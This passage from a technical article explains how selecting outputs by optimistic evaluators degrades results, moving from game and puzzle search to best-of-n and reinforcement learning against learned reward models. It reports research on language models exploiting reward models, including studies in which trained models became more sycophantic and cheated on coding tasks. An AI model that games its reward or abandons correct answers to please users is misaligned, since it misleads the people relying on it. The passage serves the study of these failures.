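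These results confirm that a single agent's optimism can feed on itself and damage its play. They don't show that an opponent is the only cure, since Double Q-learning has none. (Some other remedies take the lowest of several estimates, which Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, treat as adding an artificial adversary.)

### Looking further ahead in mazes and puzzles

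Path-finding can show whether deeper search makes matters worse, unlike Q-learning, which looks only one step ahead. In *Thinking Too Much*, the study that found some pathology in over 90% of its problems, an agent had to cross maps from a commercial role-playing game. It searched up to $d$ moves ahead, scored each position at the edge of the search by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance left, walked to the best one and searched again. The estimate ignored obstacles, so every error was optimistic, making the remaining path seem shorter than it was.

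The researchers searched 1,000 problems at every depth from 1 to 10 and called a problem pathological if going one level deeper ever raised the share of wrong moves. They then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the experiment | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 93.7% |
| Errors measured without the agent's learned corrections | 70.4% |
| New search before every move | 34.7% |
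| Pessimistic estimates with errors of the same size | 86.1% |

The biggest cause was that an agent that searched ten moves ahead then walked ten moves without searching again, while an agent that searched one move ahead searched again after every move. The learned corrections also favoured shallow search. The agent raised an estimate whenever a search showed it was too low, and agents with shallow searches revisited the same places more often and benefited more from these corrections. Neither cause has much to do with selecting overrated positions. When the researchers placed the agent on every square of each map without its learned corrections, an extra level of search turned a right move into a wrong one on only 3.9% of squares.

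Optimism seems to have affected the length of the paths more than the number of pathological problems. With pessimistic estimates, the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and close to the best possible, although severe pathology became more common. Suppose an agent picks the position with the lowest estimate from three that are all ten moves from the goal, and the evaluator's errors are 1, 3 and 6 moves. Optimistic errors give estimates of 9, 7 and 4, so the agent picks the position with the largest error. Pessimistic errors give estimates of 11, 13 and 16, so it picks the one with the smallest. Searching deeper adds positions to choose from, which makes the selected estimate less accurate when the errors are optimistic and more accurate when they are pessimistic.

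An evaluator with only pessimistic errors could therefore partly replace an opponent. But the researchers built theirs by adding errors to the true distances, which a real agent doesn't know.

The eight-puzzle gives similar results. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams computed the true distance to the solution for all 181,440 solvable positions, added noise, and compared searches five moves deep with searches one move deep. Pessimistic evaluators caused the least pathology, optimistic ones the most, and evaluators with errors in both directions fell in between. This agrees with Sadikov and Bratko's earlier finding that pessimistic evaluators beat optimistic ones in real-time search, where the agent must move before finding a complete solution.

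Deeper search could still help without a pessimistic evaluator. When the evaluator's errors went in both directions, Piltaver and colleagues found that searching five moves deep led to fewer wrong moves if the evaluator used ten or more distinct scores, and to more only when it used fewer than ten.

Luštrek found, by contrast, that optimistic evaluators do better on artificial trees, but it mattered more that the estimate never fell from one position to the next along a path. The path-finding agents did not benefit from a similar property, so the advantage of pessimism probably depends on the type of problem and search.

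Other causes of single-agent pathology are the same as in games. Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, generated 10,000 artificial trees for each combination of settings. Deeper search was most harmful for a single agent under the same three conditions that Nau and colleagues had identified in games (dissimilar neighbours, many moves and few distinct scores). Similarity between neighbours mattered most, and setting it to its maximum mostly removed the pathology.

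Single-agent search may still be more vulnerable to pathology than two-player search. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* reports that 19.7% of eight-puzzle positions were pathological in that study by Nau and colleagues, compared with 5.5% to 9.2% in two chess endgames. However, the puzzle and the endgames differ in many ways besides the presence of an opponent.

### Rubik's Cube

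A Rubik's Cube has so many positions that random moves almost never solve it, so a program has to rely heavily on its evaluator to find a solution. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) describes DeepCube, which combined a learned evaluator with MCTS. On cubes scrambled with 1,000 random moves, its median solving time was 10 minutes. DeepCube was much slower than a program based on human knowledge of the cube's mathematics, which took less than a second, but it examined far fewer positions than other searches guided by evaluators.

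Its successor, DeepCubeA, uses *A\* search*. This method gives each position a total

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is the evaluator's estimate of the moves remaining. The program always continues from the position with the lowest total, and it stops when the next position it selects is a solved cube.

Suppose one route solves the cube in 12 moves and another in 10, but the evaluator estimates 4 moves for the longer route and 9 for the shorter one. A\* tries the longer route first. As it proceeds, counted moves replace estimated ones, and the route's total climbs towards 12. If the evaluator never overestimates the remaining distance, the total for the shorter route stays at or below 10, so A\* finishes that one first. The optimistic error wasted time but did not affect the answer. But if the evaluator had been pessimistic and estimated 14 moves for the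 shorter route, A\* would have returned the 12-move solution.

Optimistic estimates had the opposite effect in real-time search, where they led to long detours. A\* avoids these detours because it doesn't have to act until it has a complete solution. If it explores an overrated route and then abandons it, it loses only computing time.

DeepCubeA's learned evaluator sometimes overestimates the distance to the solution, so the search isn't guaranteed to find the shortest one. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) describes how DeepCubeA also multiplies the distance estimate, $h$, by a weight greater than 1. This gives the estimate more influence on the search, which finishes sooner but finds solutions that are longer than necessary. The paper's method instead trains an evaluator to avoid overestimating the distance, without needing optimal solutions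 as training data.

*A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and McAleer, 2021) describes a later version of DeepCubeA that coped with 1,872 moves and combinations of moves at each step, 157 times as many as before. The search took less than four times as long, because the network scored all the options at once. Having more options gives the search more errors to select from through the optimizer's curse, but the program still stops only at a solved cube. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) presents general-purpose software for this approach.

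### MuZero on Atari

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is a harder test because it also has to learn how its environment works. It predicts rewards, values and promising actions for imagined future states, then runs MCTS on these predictions. The search can therefore be overoptimistic because of errors in the predicted rewards and states, as well as errors in the evaluator.

MuZero nevertheless did very well without an opponent. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested it on 57 Atari games. Its median score, measured above random play, was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the best previous program in 42 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, they trained a similar network by Q-learning without any search, which levelled off at a much lower score.

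Extra search helped MuZero less on Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept up with a program that knew the true rules even when both had up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On Atari, extra search improved the trained program's scores only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that MuZero's predictions might be less accurate on Atari.

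Search may help more in Go than on Atari because an opponent corrects the evaluator, but there are several other possible explanations. One is that MuZero already scored well on Atari with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's choice, so search had less to improve. On average, search without an opponent did not make play worse, which contradicts the strict prediction that it would.

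The result might change with much heavier search. MuZero normally used 50 simulations per move on Atari, so it selected among far fewer positions than a chess program, which examines millions. Too little search can also hurt performance. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) found that MuZero did worse on Ms. Pac-Man with 5 simulations than with 50.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) tested MuZero's uses of search separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. On a scale where random play scores 0% and full MuZero 100%, a version that looked only one step ahead scored a median of 47%. Using deeper search only to compute learning targets raised this to 69%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 67%. Planning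 helped most during learning, and looking just two steps ahead was often enough. So MuZero's success on Atari does not depend on choosing the best of a huge number of imagined futures.

### What takes the opponent's place

The programs that search successfully without an opponent all have some way of bringing true results into the search. The most powerful way is an exact test of the finished solution. Anyone can check a solution to Rubik's Cube by making the moves. DeepMind's AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and simple algebra shows whether a proposed method gives the right answer.

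Mathematical proofs are similar when the program writes them in a formal language, because a checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Suppose an evaluator ranks 50 faulty proofs above the only correct one. A program with a checker rejects all 50 and returns the correct proof, while a program that simply returns the highest-ranked proof is wrong. If the correct proof is too far down the list, the program with the checker runs out of time without returning a proof, so the failure is obvious. An exact test doesn't make the evaluator better at finding proofs, but it stops the program from accepting a bad result that the evaluator overrated. There is usually no such test for the answer a reward model scores highest.

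Agents that must act before they have a finished solution can't rely on a final check alone, but they can plan again after each real step. If an imagined path turns out to contain an obstacle, the next search starts from the agent's true position and takes the obstacle into account. In the path-finding experiments, searching before every move removed most of the pathology, and for searches deeper than one move it made the paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter. MuZero also runs a new search before each action. Replanning limits how long a program acts on a mistaken plan, but it can't undo an irreversible move or repair the evaluator. For example, the roulette program would still bet even if it planned again before every spin.

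Repairing the evaluator requires retraining it on actual results. A program tends to choose actions it overrates, and the disappointing results then lower its estimates. Van Hasselt noted that favoring highly rated actions can reduce Q-learning's overestimation, because the program tries overrated actions more often than realistically valued ones. Searching for the highest score thus tends to find the evaluator's optimistic errors, and each one found provides a correction. In a game tree, the opponent provides a similar correction before the program moves, whereas a single agent has to make the mistake first.

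The roulette experiment shows that experience alone is not enough. The program updated every bet 100,000 times and still overvalued them all, because each update combined a real payout with the highest of its own inflated estimates. Thrun and Schwartz suggested relying more on observed rewards, and MuZero does this. Its learning target on Atari adds up the real rewards of several steps before using an estimate:

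$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where each $u$ is a reward that the game really gave and $\nu$ is the value from a later search. In the example of the robot, the excess far from the goal levels off at about 1.27 if the program uses its own estimate after every step. If it counts ten real rewards first, and the robot's ten moves are good ones, the excess levels off at about 0.10.

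This kind of correction works only if the agent can make mistakes without serious harm and the true reward arrives soon enough to learn from. It is also weaker in situations the agent rarely visits, because the evaluator's errors about them remain until a search leads the agent there.

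## Choosing language model outputs by a learned reward

When people ask a language model for advice or a summary, there is usually no exact test or real reward to correct the evaluator, and developers often choose among the model's outputs by a reward model's score alone. If this is dangerous because it lacks an opponent, stronger selection should make the outputs worse. It often does, but selection by a reward model also differs from game search in other ways that could explain the decline.

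### How far best-of-n can go

Best-of-n has no opponent's turn that could lower a high score, but it can only choose among outputs that the language model produces, so it stays fairly close to the model's ordinary behaviour. Researchers measure the distance by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes the outputs it returns. To calculate it, rank all possible outputs by score and let $u$ be the share that score below a given output. For an ordinary output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n independent outputs, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is highest near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

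$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is an upper limit, because tied scores reduce the distance. The limit is 0.6 for four candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Choosing the best of n samples also can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. If one output in a million completely fools the reward model, best-of-1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of returning such an output, but best-of-1,000,000 has a 63% chance. The face-detector analogy also relied on modest selection rarely finding rare errors.

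### The first careful measurements

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of outputs. They then selected outputs by a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

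The true quality first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain from best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, for example, it would take about 5 million candidates to lose the whole gain.

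The study also tested reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The gain from reinforcement learning followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. It moved the model much further in KL divergence before quality peaked, but for a given reward-model score it eventually reached a higher true quality than best-of-n. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

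Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, so it may understate the problem.

### Measurements since 2025

More recent studies often use problems with known answers, so accuracy can replace the gold model. Yu and colleagues generated answers with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with the OASST reward model. On grade-school math problems (GSM8K), accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

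A better reward model can lead to a very different result. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used 8,192 candidates from the language model Phi-3-Mini and varied only the reward model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking one output without selection.

| Problems | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | Armo-RM (7 billion) |
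|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

Three of the four reward models improved accuracy on every set of problems, even with thousands of candidates. These figures don't show whether accuracy was higher at some smaller n. Factors other than size also mattered, since Llama-RM did better than the larger Armo-RM on two of the three sets.

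There is therefore no general value of n at which quality starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) describes four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The result also depends on how quality is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges outputs by how often they win pairwise comparisons. It shows that best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors under this measure, but that a simple variant provably can't.

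### What makes quality fall

The lack of an opponent can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality then rises steadily with the score, at the rate

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

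If true quality and the reward's error have equal variance, each extra point of score reflects, on average, half a point of true quality. The optimizer's curse makes the winning score too high, but the winning output still gets better as n grows. Quality falls only if the errors are especially bad among the highest-scoring outputs.

Rare, large errors are enough to cause this. Suppose quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, but one output in a thousand also receives an undeserved bonus of 20 points. Without the bonus, the selected output's quality would exceed the average by 1.1 with ten candidates, 1.8 with a hundred and 2.3 with a thousand. With the bonus, the figures are 1.1, 1.6 and 1.0. The last figure is so much lower because a thousand candidates usually include at least one with the bonus.

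Khalaf and colleagues tested errors of this kind on 60,000 outputs to a single prompt. They made the scores match true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. The true quality of the selected output rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, increased. If the top 5% of scores are misleading, the highest-scoring of ten candidates comes from that group 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of fifty 92% of the time. Errors among the top scores can therefore produce the full rise and fall, but the researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in real reward models.

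Reward models may make such errors because the selected outputs are unlike their training data. Gao and colleagues think this was the main cause of the decline they measured. Their example is a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Huang and colleagues calculated that if the typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary outputs is $\varepsilon$, the typical error on outputs selected from $n$ candidates can be as large as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, because selection can make the outputs with the largest errors up to $n$ times as common. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 could become 0.5 with a hundred candidates. They proved that best-of-$n$ comes close to this worst case on some problems.

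Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting a penalty for unusual outputs from the same reward model's score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs, and used its prediction error as the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was 81.1%, only slightly below its peak of 82.6%. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, but much less than without it.

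The unusual outputs therefore seem to account for much of the decline. But choosing the most typical output without using the reward model's score also worked well, with 80.3% on GSM8K and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Some of the benefit may have come from typical answers being right more often, regardless of the reward model's errors.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) isolated the effect of the amount of training data. It trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Each reward model was tested with up to 8,192 candidates, and the highest true quality it reached was recorded. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the trend continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to improve the peak again by as much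 as it rose between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a formula using $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain.

Their mathematical model also limits what a simulated opponent could contribute. It treats the true qualities of different outputs as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

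Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the probability that a given output is a possible answer to a new prompt. The limit applies to every method of choosing outputs using the comparisons. In this model, an opponent that had learned only from the same comparisons could not raise the limit. It would need information that the reward model's training data lacked.

The fact that the reward model is fixed is a less convincing explanation for the difference from games, because a chess program's evaluator doesn't change during a search either. The difference is in training, since AlphaZero keeps retraining its evaluator on games its own search has produced, while a reward model may never learn from the outputs it selects. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve for reinforcement learning that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, and training a new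 reward model for each, would raise the final quality by $\beta d\log k$. The calculation assumes that every new reward model behaves like the first.

The last difference is that no final result corrects the score. DeepSeek avoided this problem when it trained R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length before answering. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek had found that a neural reward model might be exploited in large-scale reinforcement learning. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says R1-Zero solved 77.9% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for an earlier model built on the same base. The two models differ in more than their rewards, but heavy optimisation without an opponent worked when a rule could check the answer.

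None of these studies adds an opponent while keeping everything else the same, so they can't measure how much an opponent would help. They do show that a better reward model, more data or a penalty on unusual outputs can reduce the decline without an opponent.

### Search guided by step-by-step scores

Best-of-n scores only finished outputs. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so a program can build a tree of partial solutions and abandon those that score poorly. Every level of this tree is a MAX layer, and the program relies on the evaluator at every step instead of once at the end.

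*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several ways of using the same process reward model with a 7-billion-parameter language model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8, which chose among eight solutions by the score of the final step, solved 72.7% of problems on average. *Beam search*, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, solved up to 71.9%, and MCTS solved 71.2%. Neither tree search differed from best-of-8 by a statistically significant amount, but both generated far more text.

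A greedier search, which always continued from the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, did much worse, solving only 46.0% of the problems. It also finished fewer solutions than the other methods, so the evaluator's errors may not explain the whole gap. MCTS depended less on the doubtful scores of partial solutions, because it averaged only the scores of finished ones. The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was weaker still on kinds of problems the reward model had not seen in training.

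In 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight independent attempts was correct, so the language model often produced a correct answer that best-of-8 did not choose. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls this shortfall the "verifier gap" (a *verifier* is an evaluator that judges whether a solution is correct). It also reports that learned step scores guide search much less efficiently than Monte Carlo estimates, which are made by completing a partial solution many times.

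Beam search guided by a verifier can do better than independent attempts at small budgets but worse at larger ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared it with independent attempts that used no verifier, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. The table shows the difference in percentage points on the MATH problems, for a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.

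| Finished solutions | Easiest problems | Level 4 | Level 4, unseen in training | Hardest problems | Hardest, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

Leaving a difficulty level out of training increased the loss, which again suggests that outputs unlike the training data are a cause. The comparison is imperfect because the language model, like the verifier, was trained without those problems.

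These results don't show that beam search gives worse final answers than best-of-n, because someone would still have to pick the correct solution from the 32. Independent attempts also have an advantage on this measure because they are more varied. But Yu, Li and Wang traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches to steps where the verifier rejected every partial solution that could have led to the right answer.

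As in games, a simulated opponent would not save a good partial solution that the verifier underrates. It could expose mistakes in the competing solutions only if the verifier can recognise them.

A better verifier can help. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a verifier that reasons in words before giving a score. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500 problems, adding candidates improved accuracy more when this verifier chose among them than when a conventional process reward model did.

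### Why MCTS has transferred poorly

Practitioners who have tried MCTS with language models mostly blame their problems on the number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a good evaluator, and they don't mention the lack of an opponent.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, stresses how many ways a language model can continue a text. AlphaZero's search formula relies on counts of how often the program has tried each move. These counts become informative in Go because the program returns to promising moves many times, but a language model will almost never produce the same line of reasoning twice. Even with only two plausible choices for each word, a 20-word step would have about a million versions. Nearly all would have a count of zero, so the counts would give the search little guidance about where to look next.

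Jang also points out that Go has a definite result, which makes its positions easier to evaluate than partly finished reasoning. He suspects that AlphaZero's formula would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem. He considers the question open and expects researchers to return to some form of forward search.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek's developers gave two reasons for abandoning MCTS early in their work on R1. First, the full search tree would be exponentially larger than in chess, so they limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, which could leave the model stuck with the best of a poor set of options. Second, they found it hard to train an evaluator that could judge small steps. Without a reliable evaluator, they could not use search to keep improving the model the way AlphaZero does.

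The report describes similar trouble with process reward models. Single steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the report states that using a learned model to check them "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

The developers add that their failures don't prove these methods can't work and MCTS could still complement R1's long reasoning. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each, and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. Taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

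MCTS has since been used in training, on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSearch* (2025) treats 256 tokens (words or parts of words) as a single move, which reduces the number of branching points and limits a solution to about 64 moves. It also tests moves of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer moves left the tree with fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

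## Training against an adversary that attacks the evaluator

Choosing by a learned score involves only MAX layers, so researchers have tried adding a minimising player. The task gives this player no moves, so the designers have to invent some. In some designs, the player chooses which of several evaluators' scores to use. In others, it searches for outputs that an evaluator overrates, and the developers retrain the evaluator on those outputs.

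### The lowest of several estimates

The simplest design keeps several estimates of the same value and trusts the lowest. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, applied this to Q-learning to reduce its overestimation. Their program learns $N$ estimates from different random samples of its experience and updates them towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i} Q_i(s',a')$$

With one estimate, this is ordinary Q-learning. With more, taking the minimum works like an opponent who answers each action by choosing the estimate that rates it lowest. This opponent sees the estimates but not the true values, so it can remove an optimistic error only if at least one estimate doesn't contain it. It also selects estimates that are wrongly low.

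Suppose $M$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$. Lan and colleagues proved that the average bias is then

$$\gamma\tau\left[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right]$$

For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, ignoring the discount, one estimate makes the value 0.067 too high. Two estimates reduce this bias to 0.026, three remove almost all of it, and eight make the value 0.052 too low. But if all the estimates contain the same errors, the bias stays at 0.067 regardless of how many there are.

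TD3, a method that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes a minimum. One network, the actor, chooses the next action $a'$, and two others, the critics, score it. The learning target is

$$r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Training doesn't take an explicit maximum over actions, but it pushes the actor towards actions that score well, so the actor still favours overrated ones. If one critic scores an action at +9 and the other at −4, the target uses the lower score, −4. If both critics overrate the action, the target is still too high.

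Too much pessimism can also do harm, as Lan and colleagues showed with a tiny problem. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a choice of eight actions, each of which gives a random reward and ends the episode. When these rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, learned to go right fastest. When they averaged +0.1, ordinary Q-learning learned to go left fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. A program that underrates an action may rarely try it and so never correct the mistake.

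In seven games and control tasks, the maxmin method did as well as or better than the alternatives. In the three where it finished clearly ahead, it learned more slowly at first.

### An opponent who cannot affect the world

Lee and Lee made the opponent explicit in a method they call dummy adversarial Q-learning. The program keeps $N$ estimates and adds a constant $b_i$ to the reward whenever it updates estimate $i$:

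$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + b_i + \gamma \max_{a'}\min_{j} Q_j(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. If all the constants are zero, this is maxmin Q-learning. A second version, minmax, swaps the maximum and the minimum.

The proof that this is a two-player game is short. Michael Littman's minimax Q-learning, from 1994, learns a value $Q(s,a,i)$ for each state $s$, action $a$ and opponent's reply $i$:

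$$Q(s,a,i) \leftarrow Q(s,a,i) + \alpha\Big[r(s,a,i) + \gamma \max_{a'}\min_{j} Q(s',a',j) - Q(s,a,i)\Big]$$

We can imagine an opponent whose only move is to pick a number $i$ from 1 to $N$, which adds $b_i$ to our reward but doesn't affect the next state. If we write $Q_i(s,a)$ for $Q(s,a,i)$ and $r + b_i$ for $r(s,a,i)$, the two rules are identical. Existing proofs that minimax Q-learning converges therefore cover the dummy version too, and Lee and Lee use one of these proofs to bound the average error after a given number of updates.

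The order of the maximum and the minimum decides who moves last, and so which way the bias tends to go. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the program has these estimates:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Estimate 2 | −2 | +2 |

In the maxmin version, the opponent sees our action and then chooses an estimate. The lower estimate for each action is −2, so the value is −2. In the minmax version, the opponent chooses an estimate first, and we then pick the action with the highest value under that estimate. The value is +2 whichever estimate the opponent chooses. In game trees, too, the player who chose last before the leaves gained from the noise. Even the minmax value can't exceed the maximum that ordinary Q-learning would take from any single estimate, because it is the lowest of those maxima.

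Lee and Lee tested the method on three small problems, averaging over 10,000 runs. In a grid where the best route earns 0.2 per step, ordinary Q-learning stayed around −1. The minmax version with no constants approached 0.2, and constants of −5 and −10 improved it further. The second problem was much like Lan and colleagues' choice between left and right, with rewards on the left averaging −0.1. With constants of −1 and −2, the minmax version reached the ideal rate of going right by about the 180th episode, while Double Q-learning was still biased.

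The constants make these results hard to interpret. Lee and Lee argue that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true of a task that never ends, but here the constant is added more times in longer episodes. Going right takes one step and going left takes two, so going left incurs an extra −2. The program learns that left is 2.1 worse than right, when it is only 0.1 worse. If left had been 0.1 better, the same constants would have made it look 1.9 worse. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from changing the task, not from the opponent correcting errors.

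The evidence is mixed when the constants are absent or too small to change the task noticeably. With no constants, the minmax version beat ordinary Q-learning in the grid but learned very slowly in the left-or-right problem when there were 20 actions on the left. In the third problem, where the constants were only 0.0001 and 0.0002, the dummy method still learned fastest, which Lee and Lee attribute to more even exploration.

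### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, the equivalent is to train several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, and combine their scores cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining them are cases of one formula. If $r$ is the score from a randomly chosen member, the combined score is

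$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest. In between, the result is roughly the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models score one answer at 9, 8 and 1, and another at 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 to 5. With $\beta = 10$ its combined score is 5.3, still above the second answer's 5, but with $\beta = 2$ it falls to 3.1 and the second answer ranks higher. If all three models score a bad answer at 9, its combined score is 9 for any $\beta$.

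The lowest score can also guide training without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on comparisons between answers, and the model's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models this way and uses the lowest reward that any of them implies.

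Ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't stop it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, either on one reward model's score or on the average of several. They measured sycophancy, defined as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on one score and 49.8% after training on the average. The share of coding tasks on which the model cheated was 3.8%, 56.9% and 40.6%, respectively. Using the average instead of one score also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 66.9. These results don't show how well training on the ensemble's lowest score would work, because one member's very high score can raise an average.

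The members of an ensemble need to make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles in earlier experiments held up better when each member had its own pretraining run than when the members differed only in their final training. Even with separate pretraining runs, all members shared some failures.

Selecting answers by the average score of several reward models may even increase the shared error in the winning answer. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, each reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and half the variance is common to all the models. With one reward model, the winning answer scores 3.2 too high on average, of which 1.6 comes from the shared error. With the average of five, the winner scores only 2.5 too high, but 2.1 of that comes from the shared error. Averaging removes much of the error specific to each model,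 so the choice of winner depends more on the shared error.

Another cautious rule is to penalise unusual outputs. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, this reduced the decline in best-of-n. They also proved that such a penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified mathematical model, which they don't claim describes language realistically.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that first learn from a fixed set of data while staying close to their original behaviour. A stricter limit on departing from that behaviour increased exploitation of the reward model once the language model started learning from its own new outputs, although developers might expect it to make later training safer.

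Penalising disagreement is also a problem because members often disagree about good answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and answer quality, using a larger reward model's score as the measure of quality. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, so a penalty would mostly add noise. It was −0.70 on answers from a network trained to provoke disagreement. They concluded that strong disagreement is more useful for finding bad answers than as a constant penalty.

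### Searching for overrated answers

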